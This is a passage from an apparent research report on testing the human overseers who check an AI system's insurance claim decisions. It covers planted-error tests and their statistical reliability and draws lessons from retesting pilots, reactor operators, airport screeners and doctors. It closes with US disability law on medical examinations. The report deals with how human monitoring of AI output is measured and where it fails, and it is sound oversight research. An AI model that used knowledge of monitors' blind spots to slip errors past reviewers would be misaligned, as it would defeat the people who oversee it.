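British breast screening instead uses a separate exam called PERFORMS, which all UK readers of screening mammograms must take, according to Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance*. Twice a year, readers assess 60 difficult cases, a mixture of cancers, harmless growths and normal breasts. Biopsies have confirmed the cancers, and each normal case has at least three years of follow-up, so the examiners can be unusually sure of the right answers.

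The scheme distinguishes clearly between groups of readers. *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers* (Chen, 2016) compared 59 new readers with 726 experienced readers on the same cases. The new readers found 72% of the cancers, and the experienced readers found 86%.

The test is much worse at predicting how an individual reader will do at work. Among 452 readers in England, the correlation between test results and three years of actual screening was only 0.18 for cancer detection and 0.15 for the share of women recalled for more tests. (A correlation of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none.) The 56 readers whom the scheme had marked as outliers at least once found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, against 7.9 for the others. That gap matters for patients, but the two groups overlap a lot, and a single outlying result would be a poor reason to end someone's career.

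Part of the weakness comes from the comparison rather than the exam. A reader who examined 4,500 women over the three years, the minimum for inclusion, would have found only about 35 cancers, so the record of real work is a small sample. The insurer would have the same problem if it checked its test against real missed errors. The test also differs from real screening because roughly a third of its cases are cancers and no patient is waiting for the result. As one would expect, readers recalled about 37% of cases in the test and 5% in real screening.

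### What 20 planted errors can tell the insurer

Suppose that 50 of the insurer's 60 overseers truly catch 85% of errors and the other ten catch 70%. The insurer doesn't know who is who. If each planted error is equally hard and each catch is independent of the others, the chance of catching exactly k out of n errors follows the binomial formula:

P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

An overseer who catches 15 or fewer out of 20 fails, so the probability of failing is the sum of the chances of each of those scores. An overseer with a true hit rate of 85% fails about 17% of the time, and one with a true hit rate of 70% passes about 24% of the time. About 16 people fail, and more than half of them are competent.

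| | 20 planted errors, pass mark 16 | 100 planted errors, pass mark 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an 85% overseer fails | 17% | 7% |
| Chance that a 70% overseer passes | 24% | 2% |
| Expected number who fail | 16 | 13 |
| Competent people among them | 8 or 9 | 3 |
| Weak overseers who pass | 2 or 3 | Usually none |
| Reliability | 0.31 | 0.69 |

The reliability figures are calculated from the invented numbers, but they are close to the airport's. The insurer would need to plant about 180 errors per person to reach a reliability of 0.8.

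Even with 100 planted errors in the test, about a quarter of the overseers who fail are competent. This is mainly because competent overseers outnumber weak ones by five to one, so failing even a small share of them produces several wrongful failures. The share of failures that are wrongful grows as the proportion of competent overseers rises.

A cheaper option is to give everyone who fails a second 20-error test and remove only those who fail both. On average this removes one or two competent overseers and about six weak ones, but leaves four weak ones in the job. The insurer has to decide whether it is worse to remove competent overseers or to keep weak ones. If a missed error can kill someone, it may be right to stand down a few competent overseers until they pass a longer test, but that would be hard to justify for routine travel claims.

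An overseer who reviews 40 claims a day sees nearly 9,000 a year, so 100 planted errors would be only about 1% of the work. An insurer could manage that number by spreading the test over the year, but it would then learn about a weak overseer months late.

### Does training or testing improve detection?

The trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan is discouraging but doesn't show that training fails, because it had no untrained comparison group. The doctors might have done even worse without the course.

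General expertise seems to help somewhat. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public judged tutoring decisions with labels from an AI. When the label was wrong, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and members of the public 75.5%.

Other experiments changed what people saw instead of training them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims with help from an AI. Showing them only the evidence the AI had gathered, without its verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed (64.0%, against 61.5% without help). No other form of help in the study raised accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, which are the questions an overseer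 has to do well on. Seeing the AI's top two answers helped people considerably when the AI was right but made no meaningful difference when it was wrong, and people adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

None of these experiments trained overseers and then retested them with planted errors, so they don't show how much a good course could help. The evidence that testing itself can improve people's attention is better, though it comes from simpler tasks. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters on a screen. In one experiment, adding trials with planted targets and feedback throughout the session raised detection of the other rare targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, without significantly increasing false alarms.

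This is consistent with the finding by Caruso and colleagues that feedback after every trial makes people more cautious about reporting a target when targets are rare, since most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on the planted trials, all of which contained a target, so targets seemed more common than they were. An insurer that wants alert overseers should probably do the same, telling them when they catch or miss a planted error but not confirming each routine approval.

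However, when students searched for two letters and the researchers planted only one of them, detection of the other did not improve. If the insurer plants only wrong refusals, it shouldn't expect its overseers to get better at noticing wrong payments. Other attempts have had mixed results. In an earlier experiment, described in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, bursts of frequent targets increased both detection and false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known targets worked no better than having two people read each case.

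PERFORMS provides some evidence from professionals. In 2021 its organisers offered an optional set of cases designed to reduce unnecessary recalls. Among the 317 readers who took this set and the regular tests before and after it, Chen and colleagues report significantly fewer recalls afterwards, which is an improvement only if the readers still found the cancers.

### Checklists and disputed answers

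Regulators will face the same measurement problems when they check whether oversight works. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), Langer, Lazar and Baum expect tests of compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act to fall between two extremes, a checklist and an experiment. The checklist would cover such things as whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. In the experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers record which errors they detect and whether they override them correctly.

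A checklist is cheap but shows only that certain arrangements exist. An experiment gives real evidence of proficiency but needs specialists to run it, and its results may not transfer to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives unclear results. That seems sensible for small companies, but a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong. An inspector might do better to run small experiments at a random sample of companies, including some whose checklists show no problems.

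Neither method works well when the examiners can't tell which answers are correct. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. Similarly, two experienced claims adjusters may read the same exclusion clause differently. If four of the insurer's 20 planted errors are debatable and an overseer disagrees with the examiner about all four, she must catch all the other 16 to pass.

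The insurer could plant only clear errors, by taking a decision that everyone accepts and changing it so that it is clearly wrong. The answer key is then reliable, but the test doesn't measure how overseers handle hard cases, where customers most need a good reviewer. The insurer could instead ask a panel of experts for the answers and drop any item on which they disagree. This also leaves out the hard cases, and if the experts agree on a wrong answer, overseers who make the same mistake are marked correct. For debatable files, it may be fairer to test whether the overseer noticed the difficulty and referred the case to someone senior, which an examiner can judge without knowing the right outcome.

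Some supposedly sound files will contain real errors that nobody has noticed, and an overseer who spots one would be wrongly scored as raising a false alarm. Someone should therefore re-examine each flagged file before counting the flag as a false alarm. With long pieces of AI-written code, even re-examination may not settle whether the overseer was right.

### When the model is updated

Langer and colleagues leave open whether an update to the AI system or a change of staff should trigger new tests. The experiments with planted letters suggest that practice on the old version's errors may direct overseers' attention away from the new version's, which is one reason to retest after an update.

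Replacing the test is slow because the insurer first has to find out what the new version of the system gets wrong. If the new version errs in 1% of claims, the insurer has to re-examine about 10,000 decisions to collect 100 real errors. If the supplier updates the system every three months, an overseer who sees 100 planted errors over a year sees only about 25 per version, barely more than in the original test.

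The insurer could keep a core of errors that matter under any version, such as ignoring a document or applying the wrong policy, and add a few new ones after each update. Five new errors for each of the 60 overseers make 300 observations. If everyone gets different errors, that is enough to estimate the team's hit rate on the new version to within about four percentage points. The insurer would quickly learn whether the team as a whole can supervise the update, but five errors are far too few to assess any one person.

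## How are pilots, reactor operators, airport screeners and doctors retested, and has it worked?

If the insurer retested experienced staff, it would be following US airlines, nuclear plants and airports, which have done so for decades. Doctors in the UK and the US must also renew their credentials periodically. Regulators have learned a lot from this about how to run a test, but there is surprisingly little evidence that retesting makes the work safer.

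| Who | How often | What they face | Who examines | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airline captains | A check every 12 months, plus a check or simulator course every 6 | Emergencies and manoeuvres, mostly in a simulator | The airline's own check pilots or the federal regulator | No airline flying until they pass |
| US reactor operators | An operating test every year and a written exam every two | Plant knowledge and simulated emergencies | The plant, though the regulator can take over | Retraining before they return to duty |
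| US airport screeners | An evaluation every year, plus operational tests | Skills, knowledge and work record | The government agency that runs screening | Retraining after a failed operational test, loss of the job after a failed evaluation |
| UK doctors | An appraisal every year and a decision usually every five | A portfolio and a discussion, with no exam | Another doctor, then a senior doctor and the regulator | Deferral, or loss of the licence for not taking part |
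| US internists | An exam every ten years or short questions every quarter | Medical knowledge | A private board | Loss of certification but not of the licence |

### Airline pilots

US rules bar an airline captain from flying without a proficiency check in the past 12 months, according to LegalFix's *Proficiency checks*. The captain must also have completed a check or an approved simulator course in the past six months. The examiner is usually a senior pilot at the same airline, approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The check includes emergencies that rarely happen on real flights, such as an engine failure during take-off.

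Since March 2019, captains have had to take the yearly check in the type of aircraft they fly. Someone who passes in an Airbus A320 needs another check to command a Boeing 737, even though many of the skills carry over. AI overseers have no equivalent rule, although AESIA, the Spanish agency, comes close by asking for special attention to training after each new version of a system.

If a pilot botches a manoeuvre during a check, the examiner may give extra training on the spot and ask the pilot to try again. A pilot who still can't do it must stop flying for the airline until they pass. The result also goes into a federal database of pilots' records. A proficiency check can replace some of a pilot's recurrent flight training, according to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations.

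In FLYING's *Salt Lake CQ, and Skiing Too*, an airline captain describes a two-day simulator session every six months. The captain also has medical exams, online courses and line checks, in which an examiner watches an ordinary flight. Training used to focus on the aircraft's systems, the captain recalls, but is now shorter and more practical, partly to save money. The captain used to be anxious about these simulator sessions but now looks forward to them. This is one person's view, but it contrasts with the complaints and lawsuits that retesting has provoked among doctors.

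Pilots work in crews, so testing one pilot alone can miss part of the job. The FAA once proposed that airlines train and evaluate pilots as complete crews and include realistic simulated flights in their recurrent training.

One minor rule uses trainees' failures to judge the training itself. Airlines may let new trainees who progress quickly skip some of their programmed flight hours. But if trainees at one training base fail 20% of the flight checks taken under this rule within six months, the base can no longer let trainees skip hours until the FAA finds that its training has improved, according to eCFR, an online edition of federal regulations.

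It is hard to show that the checks prevent crashes. Airline flying has become very safe, but aircraft and air traffic control improved over the same decades, and no airline could leave half its captains unchecked as a comparison group. The case for the checks rests mainly on logic. Without them, most captains would never practise an engine failure on take-off, and a captain who faces one has only seconds to respond.

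Like a pilot, an AI overseer may go a long time without facing a serious error, though an overseer who reviews claims has more time to think. A scheduled simulator check mainly tests how a pilot responds to a problem. It is less useful for testing whether the pilot notices one, because the pilot knows that something is about to go wrong. Copying this check for AI overseers would therefore leave out what they most need, which is practice in noticing errors.

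### Reactor operators

eCFR's *Licenses* sets out the US rules for reactor operators. The people who run a reactor's controls must hold a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The licence lasts six years and covers only the named controls at one plant. To keep it, operators must take back-to-back requalification programmes of up to two years each. They must pass a written exam in each programme and an operating test every year.

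The default programme lists events that operators must handle, either at the plant or on a simulator. They practise some every year, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, and others every two years. One of the two-yearly events is a malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction, so reactor operators already practise something very like an AI overseer's main task. A plant can replace the default programme with its own if the NRC approves it. A simulator used for this training must reproduce the plant's general behaviour, and its controls must be arranged like the real ones.

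Operators must also work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to stay active. Anyone who falls short has to spend 40 hours working under a licensed colleague before returning, including a complete tour of the plant. This protects against loss of skill without the expense of an exam. The insurer could do something similar for an overseer returning from six months' leave. It would do less for an overseer who has spent those six months approving correct decisions, since that person has been active but has hardly practised catching errors.

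Plants run the simulator test with whole crews and grade the crew as well as its individual members. Crew grading can reveal poor communication among people who are each competent. Individual grading matters because a strong colleague can cover for a weak one. The same problem would arise at the insurer if junior overseers referred difficult files to a senior one. Their combined results could look excellent even if the juniors referred everything and recognised very few errors themselves.

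The plant writes and marks the exams, and it has a reason to be lenient because every failure leaves a gap in the shift schedule. As a check, the NRC must approve the programme, and it can ask for copies of the exams or give the exam itself. The plant must also keep each operator's answers until the licence comes up for renewal.

The NRC used to do more of the examining. According to the Federal Register (1994), rules that took effect in 1987 added simulator requirements and allowed the NRC to give the exam instead of accepting a plant's word. For some years the NRC also examined every operator itself during each six-year licence. It dropped that requirement in 1994 and now relies mainly on inspecting the plants' own programmes. A newer set of reactor rules lets the NRC review the exams and have someone present while operators take them, according to eCFR. Under those rules, the plant must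 remove an operator who fails or misses the exam from licensed duties, according to the copy at CustomsMobile.

eCFR's *Implementation* requires the NRC to use one published set of criteria, NUREG-1021, to prepare and mark the exams for new operator licences at power reactors. The standard needs ongoing upkeep even though reactors change slowly. The NRC added an answer about the yearly operating test to *Operator Licensing Program Feedback*, its running list of answers to questions about the exams, as recently as September 2025.

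Under the older rules, an operator who fails may still return to licensed duties, but the NRC may first require additional training and proof that the operator has completed it. As with pilots, nobody can say how many accidents retesting has prevented. Serious reactor accidents are too rare for a before-and-after comparison, and every operator takes the tests, so there is no untested group to compare them with.

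### Airport screeners

Screeners at US airports have a job much closer to an AI overseer's, because they look at one image after another for something that is almost never there. The U.S. Code requires the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to evaluate every screener every year. To stay in the job, a screener must still meet all the entry standards, have a satisfactory record of "performance and attention to duty", and show the current knowledge and skills to do the work effectively.

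In addition to the yearly evaluation, the TSA must run operational tests. A screener who fails one may not perform the function tested until they complete remedial training. The law doesn't bar the screener from other work, so someone who misses a weapon on the X-ray screen could presumably still check identity documents. That would be a sensible model for the insurer, since an overseer who misses errors in disability claims might still be able to review travel claims while retraining.

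The law also requires a separate test for each piece of equipment before a screener may use it. Since 2018, it has required recurring training that addresses weaknesses found in covert tests, so when undercover testers find a new way to get a weapon through, other screeners should learn about it. An insurer could likewise train all its overseers on errors that some of them missed.

Screeners have little collective power to resist retesting, because the law forbids them to strike. The TSA employs most screeners, writes the standard and judges whether they meet it, so a screener who thinks an evaluation was unfair faces the same agency in all three roles.

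It is also disputed whether the yearly evaluation works. In 2015, US news media reported that undercover investigators had got mock weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 tests. Screeners at those checkpoints had been subject to the yearly evaluation for more than a decade. The result suggests that an organisation's staff can all be up to date with their evaluations and still miss nearly everything in a hard test. It doesn't prove that the evaluation was useless, because 70 tests by determined insiders are weak evidence of how screeners perform against ordinary smugglers, and machines and procedures may have caused some of the failures.

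Buser and colleagues provide better evidence from a European airport, where screeners who caught more fake threats in daily work also did better in covert tests. This supports testing people frequently during their normal work, which is quite different from a yearly evaluation.

### Revalidation in the UK

Since December 2012, British doctors have had to go through revalidation to keep their licence. It doesn't involve an exam and is built around a yearly appraisal, in which the doctor discusses a portfolio of evidence with an appraiser. UMbRELLA's *Evaluating the regulatory impact of medical revalidation* (2018), an independent study commissioned by the doctors' regulator, the General Medical Council (GMC), explains the process. The portfolio includes training, feedback from patients and colleagues, complaints, and an analysis of significant events. Usually every five years, a senior doctor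 known as the responsible officer recommends that the GMC revalidate the doctor, defer the decision, or treat the doctor as not having engaged.

None of these is a finding that the doctor isn't good enough. A responsible officer with serious concerns can refer the doctor to the separate fitness-to-practise procedure run by the General Medical Council (GMC). Revalidation mostly catches doctors who don't take part. By March 2018, responsible officers had made recommendations about 198,142 doctors, and 96% of those doctors had revalidated, according to the GMC's *Revalidation*. The GMC had also withdrawn 3,984 licences from doctors who failed to engage.

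About 22% of the doctors had at least one deferral, often because they hadn't yet collected enough evidence. The GMC calls deferral a neutral act, but some groups are deferred more often than others. Excluding trainees, whose dates often move for administrative reasons, 18% of recommendations for black and minority ethnic doctors were deferrals, compared with 14% for white doctors. The figure was 13% for graduates of UK medical schools and 25% for those who had trained elsewhere in Europe. The gap between women (27%) and men (21%) disappears when trainees are excluded. An employer that replaces its test with portfolios and conversations to avoid unequal results may still get them.

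Revalidation increased the number of appraisals. Among hospital consultants (senior doctors) in England, the yearly appraisal rate rose from 64% in 2010 to 88% in 2015/16. It is less clear whether the appraisals made anyone a better doctor. In UMbRELLA's 2015 survey, 42.4% of doctors said they had changed some aspect of their practice, behaviour or learning after their latest appraisal. About 80% of the changes they described concerned knowledge, skills and performance, and most of those were changes in the training they did. A few were more concrete, such as one surgeon's report of changing a surgical technique and reducing blood loss. But these are doctors' own accounts, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who weren't appraised.

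The study also looked for signs that employers were catching problems earlier, which should eventually have reduced the number of serious cases they referred to the GMC. Referrals from employers rose in the years before revalidation began and then fell back to their pre-2009 level, but UMbRELLA found no statistical evidence of a further drop. Appraisers did find some problems, particularly with doctors' health and workplaces, and often dealt with them successfully.

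In the survey, 46% of doctors agreed that the process would fail to identify colleagues in difficulty earlier, and 23% disagreed. Several mentioned Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered many of his patients. One psychiatrist wrote that "Shipman would have ticked all the boxes", but hardly any competence test would detect a murderer. A more ordinary weakness is that some doctors can choose their own appraiser. One family doctor thought the worst doctors would pick a colleague who doesn't challenge them.

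UMbRELLA concluded that doctors and patient groups were confused about what revalidation was for. Differences between appraisers' standards matter little if the purpose is to help doctors develop, but they matter a lot if it is to assure patients that every doctor meets a minimum. The insurer has to choose between the same two purposes. A friendly yearly discussion of an overseer's difficult files might teach the overseer a lot, but it couldn't support a claim that all 60 overseers can catch errors.

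Revalidation takes a lot of time. In a survey cited in *Does regulation increase the rate at which doctors leave practice?* (Gutacker, Bloor and colleagues, 2019), doctors reported spending an average of 26.4 hours on their latest appraisal. If the insurer's 60 overseers each spent that long on a yearly appraisal, the total would be nearly 1,600 hours a year, roughly one full-time job.

Revalidation may also drive doctors out of practice. Gutacker and colleagues followed 19,334 hospital consultants in England from 2009. After revalidation began, consultants who hadn't yet completed it stopped practising in the National Health Service (NHS) at 2.33 times the earlier rate, after adjustment for age and other factors. Even those who had received a positive recommendation left at 1.85 times the earlier rate. Patients of the consultants who left were not significantly more likely to die within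 30 days of admission than patients of those who stayed, so this measure gives no clear evidence that the leavers were worse doctors.

These numbers probably overstate the effect. All consultants became subject to revalidation at the same time, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with, and the NHS was going through a major reorganisation. Consultants who already planned to retire soon also had little reason to prepare a portfolio, so the 2.33 figure would partly reflect people who were leaving anyway. Deaths within 30 days are a crude measure of a doctor's skill. Still, the rise is large, and it would be hard to attribute all of it to these problems.

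When doctors give their own reasons, revalidation comes up less often. The General Medical Council reports that 5% of the 45,401 doctors who gave up their licence between December 2012 and March 2018 named it as a reason. The share may be growing. *Doctors* (Merron, 2026), a health minister's written answer to Parliament, reports that revalidation requirements were the reason given in 11.1% of applications to give up a licence or leave the register in 2024, though the two figures count slightly different groups and 28% of the 2024 applications had no recorded reason. Some of these doctors had probably already stopped seeing patients and didn't want to keep up the paperwork.

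*Reforming regulatory relationships* (Tazzyman, Bryce and colleagues, 2019) found from interviews that revalidation had also turned healthcare organisations into intermediaries between doctors and the GMC. Having employers certify their own AI overseers would probably cause a similar shift, in which a manager's opinion of an employee could also affect that person's permission to work elsewhere.

The legal basis for these checks may soon change. On 3 December 2026, the UK and Scottish governments opened a new consultation on a revised draft law for the GMC, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Reconsultation on reforming the General Medical Council's legislative framework* (2026). An earlier draft would have required the GMC to assess doctors periodically but let it set the method and the maximum interval between assessments in its own rules.

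### Maintenance of certification in the US

American doctors need a state licence to practise. Many also hold a certificate in their specialty from a private board, and the dispute over retesting concerns these certificates. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) is one of 24 such boards. It has issued time-limited certificates since 1990, according to Law Street Media. To keep one, an internist must take part in a programme called maintenance of certification, which includes exams and fees.

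Courthouse News reports that no state requires ABIM certification, and that in 2019 the programme cost $160 a year plus an assessment fee. That is a small sum for a doctor, but not taking part can have serious consequences because hospitals and insurers often want certified doctors. ABIM's website lists those who don't enrol as "not certified".

In 2018, four internists sued ABIM in Kenney v. American Board of Internal Medicine. Two had stopped taking part in ABIM's recertification program, which they said affected their employment. The third had failed the exam and could no longer treat hospital inpatients, and the fourth had lost some practice privileges for a year until she retook the exam and passed, according to HealthLeaders. Other doctors supported them with a fundraising campaign that raised more than $300,000, The Hospitalist reported.

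The internists argued mainly from antitrust law, which can forbid a company with enough market power from forcing buyers of one product to buy another. They said that ABIM tied its first certificate to the renewals. The trial court dismissed the case in September 2019, ruling that the certificate and its maintenance were "part of a single product" (quoted in ABIM, 2019). A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in February 2021, including that of the monopoly power and racketeering claims (A&O Shearman, *Third Circuit Dismisses Sherman Act And RICO Claims Against Certification Board*, 2021).

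The appeals court also doubted that ABIM had forced anyone to buy. Bloomberg Law's *Medical Board Wins Appeal of Antitrust Suit Over Credentials* (2021) quotes the court as saying the facts suggested that the internists had been "able to resist the economic pressures". Two of them had refused to take part and said their careers had suffered for it.

The case concerned competition, so the courts never had to decide whether the exam measures anything useful. If a private body starts selling certificates to AI overseers and employers require them, the ruling suggests that charging for renewals won't by itself break antitrust law. It wouldn't help an employer justify dismissing someone who failed.

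Doctors had more success with state legislators. Several states, including Oklahoma and Texas, have passed laws that limit the use of maintenance of certification in decisions such as who gets a hospital post or joins an insurance network, though some of the laws have large exceptions. The boards can still offer the exam, but doctors risk less by skipping it.

ABIM has also changed the exam, which doctors traditionally took every ten years. Since 2022, they have been able to choose to answer short questions every quarter for five years instead, learning the right answers as they go. This is easier to fit around work, and one bad day matters less. The better way of planting errors at the insurer is similar, because it spreads 100 errors over a year instead of setting 20 in one sitting. But ABIM's questions still test medical knowledge, and a doctor who answers a question correctly can overlook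 the same problem in a patient.

Doctors who certified before the rules changed in 1990 kept certificates that never expire, so researchers could compare them with doctors whose certificates do. Two studies published in the medical journal JAMA in 2014 made this comparison among internists and found little or no difference in the quality of their care. The result is awkward for the boards because it is the most direct test so far of whether the requirement helps patients, but it isn't conclusive. Doctors with permanent certificates may have kept up to date on their own, and the studies used fairly broad measures that might miss what an out-of-date doctor gets wrong. The studies also didn't examine tests of other skills, such as noticing errors.

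Keeping an exam's questions secret can also be expensive. In 2014 ABIM sued a doctor for copyright infringement. He won, and in August 2026 he was seeking nearly $10 million in legal fees from the board, according to Law360's *Doctor Seeks Almost $10M Fees After NJ Copyright Win*. An employer that reuses the same planted errors will have a similar but less expensive problem, because overseers will tell each other about them.

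### What AI oversight lacks

Retesting seems to cause less resentment among pilots and reactor operators than among doctors. This may be partly because pilots know from the start of their careers that they will face checks, while many doctors qualified when they could expect to practise for life without any. The insurer should therefore find it easier to test new overseers than to impose a test on people who have done the job for years. But the regimes also differ in ways that an employer can control.

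**Pilots and reactor operators have stable tasks.** A reactor licence covers one plant, and a captain's yearly check covers one type of aircraft. Both change slowly enough for a pass to remain meaningful for a year or two. AI oversight is less stable because a model's errors can change with every update. Reactor operators must also keep up with changes to their plant as part of requalification, but someone can give them a list of those changes, while nobody has a list of a new model's errors on the day it arrives.

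The NRC's NUREG-1021 sets the standard for reactor operators' exams and the FAA prescribes the manoeuvres in a pilot's check, so a pass at one company means roughly the same as a pass at another. Standards for British doctors are less consistent. UMbRELLA found that guidance varied between the GMC, the professional colleges, the four nations and individual appraisers. AI overseers have no shared standard, and the AI Act doesn't supply one. A bank and an insurer could both say that their overseers are "certified" and mean different things. A single exam for all overseers probably wouldn't help much, because spotting a bad insurance refusal has little in common with spotting a dangerous computer command. A standard for each kind of job is more realistic.

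Realistic simulation is cheaper for AI oversight than for aviation. A flight simulator is expensive because it has to imitate a cockpit, motion and weather. A claims reviewer already works at a screen, so a copy of the usual software loaded with old files is a nearly perfect simulator. The copy doesn't reproduce the rarity of real errors or the pressure of a real queue.

Pilots and reactor operators normally take their tests as part of the job. Doctors often have to fit the work in around their patients, and many told UMbRELLA that it took them away from patients. An employer can pay overseers for the time they spend being tested, at moderate cost. At 40 claims a day, reviewing 100 files with planted errors would take each person two and a half days a year, or 150 working days for all 60 overseers. Four days a year in a simulator, as the captain in FLYING describes, would take 240 working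 days. The insurer would also have to pay someone to find the errors and write the answer key.

After failing, pilots can repeat a manoeuvre, reactor operators can retrain and internists can retake the exam. Screeners get remedial training after a failed operational test, but the law provides nothing similar after a failed yearly evaluation. The insurer's policy is harsher than most of these, because an overseer who fails one test loses the role, even though some competent people will fail a 20-error test. Retraining would be easy to add, as long as the second test used different errors. Reusing the same errors would only show whether people remember the ones they missed.

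The FAA's rule about training bases would be worth copying too. Under the assumptions used earlier, about 16 of the insurer's 60 overseers (27%) would fail the 20-error test. That is above the FAA's threshold of 20%, so under the same rule the insurer would have to examine its own training, software and test before it removed anyone.

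## When does a proficiency test become a medical examination?

The insurer may freely find out how many errors an overseer catches, but US disability law is much stricter about tests for the causes of missed errors, such as failing eyesight, a sleep disorder or early dementia. Many of the tests an employer might add, such as attention games and cameras that detect drooping eyelids, are close to being medical examinations or already are.

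### The rule for current employees

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) forbids an employer to require a medical examination of an employee, or to ask about disabilities, unless the examination or question is "job-related and consistent with business necessity". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, explains this rule most fully in its *Enforcement Guidance on Disability-Related Inquiries and Medical Examinations of Employees* (2000). The guidance isn't binding, but courts consult it. The ADA rule applies to employers with 15 or more employees, according to the EEOC's *Questions and Answers*.

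Most of the ADA's employment rules protect people with disabilities, but its limits on medical examinations protect every employee. A healthy overseer could therefore sue over an unjustified memory test. If the limits covered only people with disabilities, an employee would have to prove a disability to stop the employer from asking about one.

The rule changes with the stage of employment. Before a job offer, an employer may not require any medical examination. After a conditional offer, it may examine new recruits for almost anything, as long as it does so for everyone entering the same kind of job. Once they start work, it needs a justification to examine them. A claims adjuster who applies for an overseer's job counts as an applicant again, so the insurer has to wait until it has made a conditional offer before giving any medical test. Agency workers also count as the insurer's employees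 if it controls how they do the work.

Employers must also treat the results of a medical examination as a confidential medical record, which they may share only in limited circumstances with managers, safety staff and officials checking compliance with the ADA. An overseer's manager can see an ordinary test score, but a medical result mostly has to stay in a separate file. An employer that misclassifies a medical test as a skills test could break the law twice, by giving the test without a justification and by putting the scores on a dashboard.

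### Applying the EEOC's factors

The EEOC defines a medical examination as a test that seeks information about someone's health or their physical or mental impairments. To decide whether a test fits, it considers seven factors:

- whether a health professional gives the test
- whether a health professional interprets it
- whether its purpose is to reveal an impairment or the state of someone's health
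- whether it is invasive
- whether it measures how well someone performs a task or how their body responds to the task
- whether it normally takes place in a medical setting
- whether it uses medical equipment

One factor can be enough to make a test a medical examination. For example, an employer may test whether a worker can lift heavy loads, but the test becomes medical if the employer also measures the worker's heart rate or blood pressure (EEOC staff letter, 2007).

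A seeded-error test is almost certainly not medical. Claims experts write it, software can mark it, and it measures the work itself. The EEOC's guidance allows something very similar, a test of whether an employee can read labels or distinguish objects as part of showing that they can do the job. (A non-medical test can still disadvantage someone with a disability, which is a matter for discrimination law.)

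A reaction-time test is harder to classify, because it measures performance and needs no doctor but is meant to detect impairment. In a version sleep researchers often use, a person presses a button whenever a light appears, and slow responses suggest tiredness. If the insurer used the test only to decide whether someone should take a break, it could compare it to asking a tired-looking employee whether they feel all right, which the EEOC permits. If the software tracked each person's scores for months and reported a decline, the test would look much more like a search for an illness. Recording how long overseers spend on their files is safer, because working on those files is part of the job.

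A cognitive screen, such as the short memory and reasoning tests doctors use to look for dementia, is a medical examination because its purpose is to reveal an impairment. It would still be one if an employer gave it on a laptop and called it a "mental sharpness check".

Whether eye tracking is a medical examination depends on what the employer wants to learn from it. The EEOC's fact sheet *Wearables in the Workplace* (2024) lists eye trackers among the devices that may amount to a medical examination when they collect information about a person's physical or mental condition. A camera that measures eyelid closure to detect fatigue fits that description. Software that records whether an overseer looked at the medical report before approving a refusal measures how she did the task, so it is more likely to be non-medical. The EEOC removed the fact sheet from its website in early 2025, according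 to OCWR (2026), the office that handles workplace rights in Congress. The removal didn't change the statute, and the older guidance leads to much the same answer.

| Test | Probably medical? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in claims files | No | It measures the job itself |
| Time taken per file | No | It measures the job itself |
| Reaction-time test before a shift | Unclear | It measures performance but looks for impairment |
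| Clinical memory or reasoning screen | Yes | Its purpose is to reveal an impairment |
| Camera that detects fatigue from the eyelids | Yes | It measures the body's condition |
| Test for illegal drugs | No | The EEOC treats it as non-medical |
| Breath test for alcohol | Yes | The EEOC treats it as medical |

The factors don't explain every entry on the EEOC's lists. For instance, the guidance generally classifies lie-detector tests as non-medical, although they measure physiological responses. An employer with a new kind of test can't be sure whether it is a medical examination until a court rules on it.

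### A personality test that was medical

The leading case on disguised medical tests is the Seventh Circuit's *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center, Inc.* (2005). Rent-A-Center required employees who wanted a management job to take nine tests, which included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a psychological questionnaire that measures such things as depression, paranoia and mania. Anyone with more than 12 "weighted deviations" across the nine tests could not be promoted. Three brothers who exceeded that number sued.

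The company said it used the questionnaire only to measure personality. No psychologist interpreted the answers, and the company used a scoring method meant for job selection, not diagnosis. The trial court accepted this argument, but the appeals court rejected it because the questionnaire was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness. Someone with a paranoid personality disorder would probably score high on the paranoia scale and lose the promotion, whatever the company meant to measure. The trial court later ordered the company to remove all scores from its premises, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

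Rent-A-Center never argued that the questionnaire was a business necessity, so the court didn't consider that defence. Other appeals courts don't have to follow the decision, and MTTLR's *The ADA and Personality Testing* (2008) describes a disagreement with the Eighth Circuit over the same questionnaire.

*Karraker* is still a warning to employers shopping for an off-the-shelf attention test. Doctors assessing people for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) sometimes use a computer test in which the patient watches a long series of symbols and responds to certain ones. This resembles an overseer's job, and a vendor could easily sell the test as a measure of vigilance. Under the court's reasoning, it would probably be a medical examination even if nobody at the insurer intended to diagnose anyone. Planting errors in real claims files would test similar abilities without being a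 medical examination.

### What counts as business necessity?

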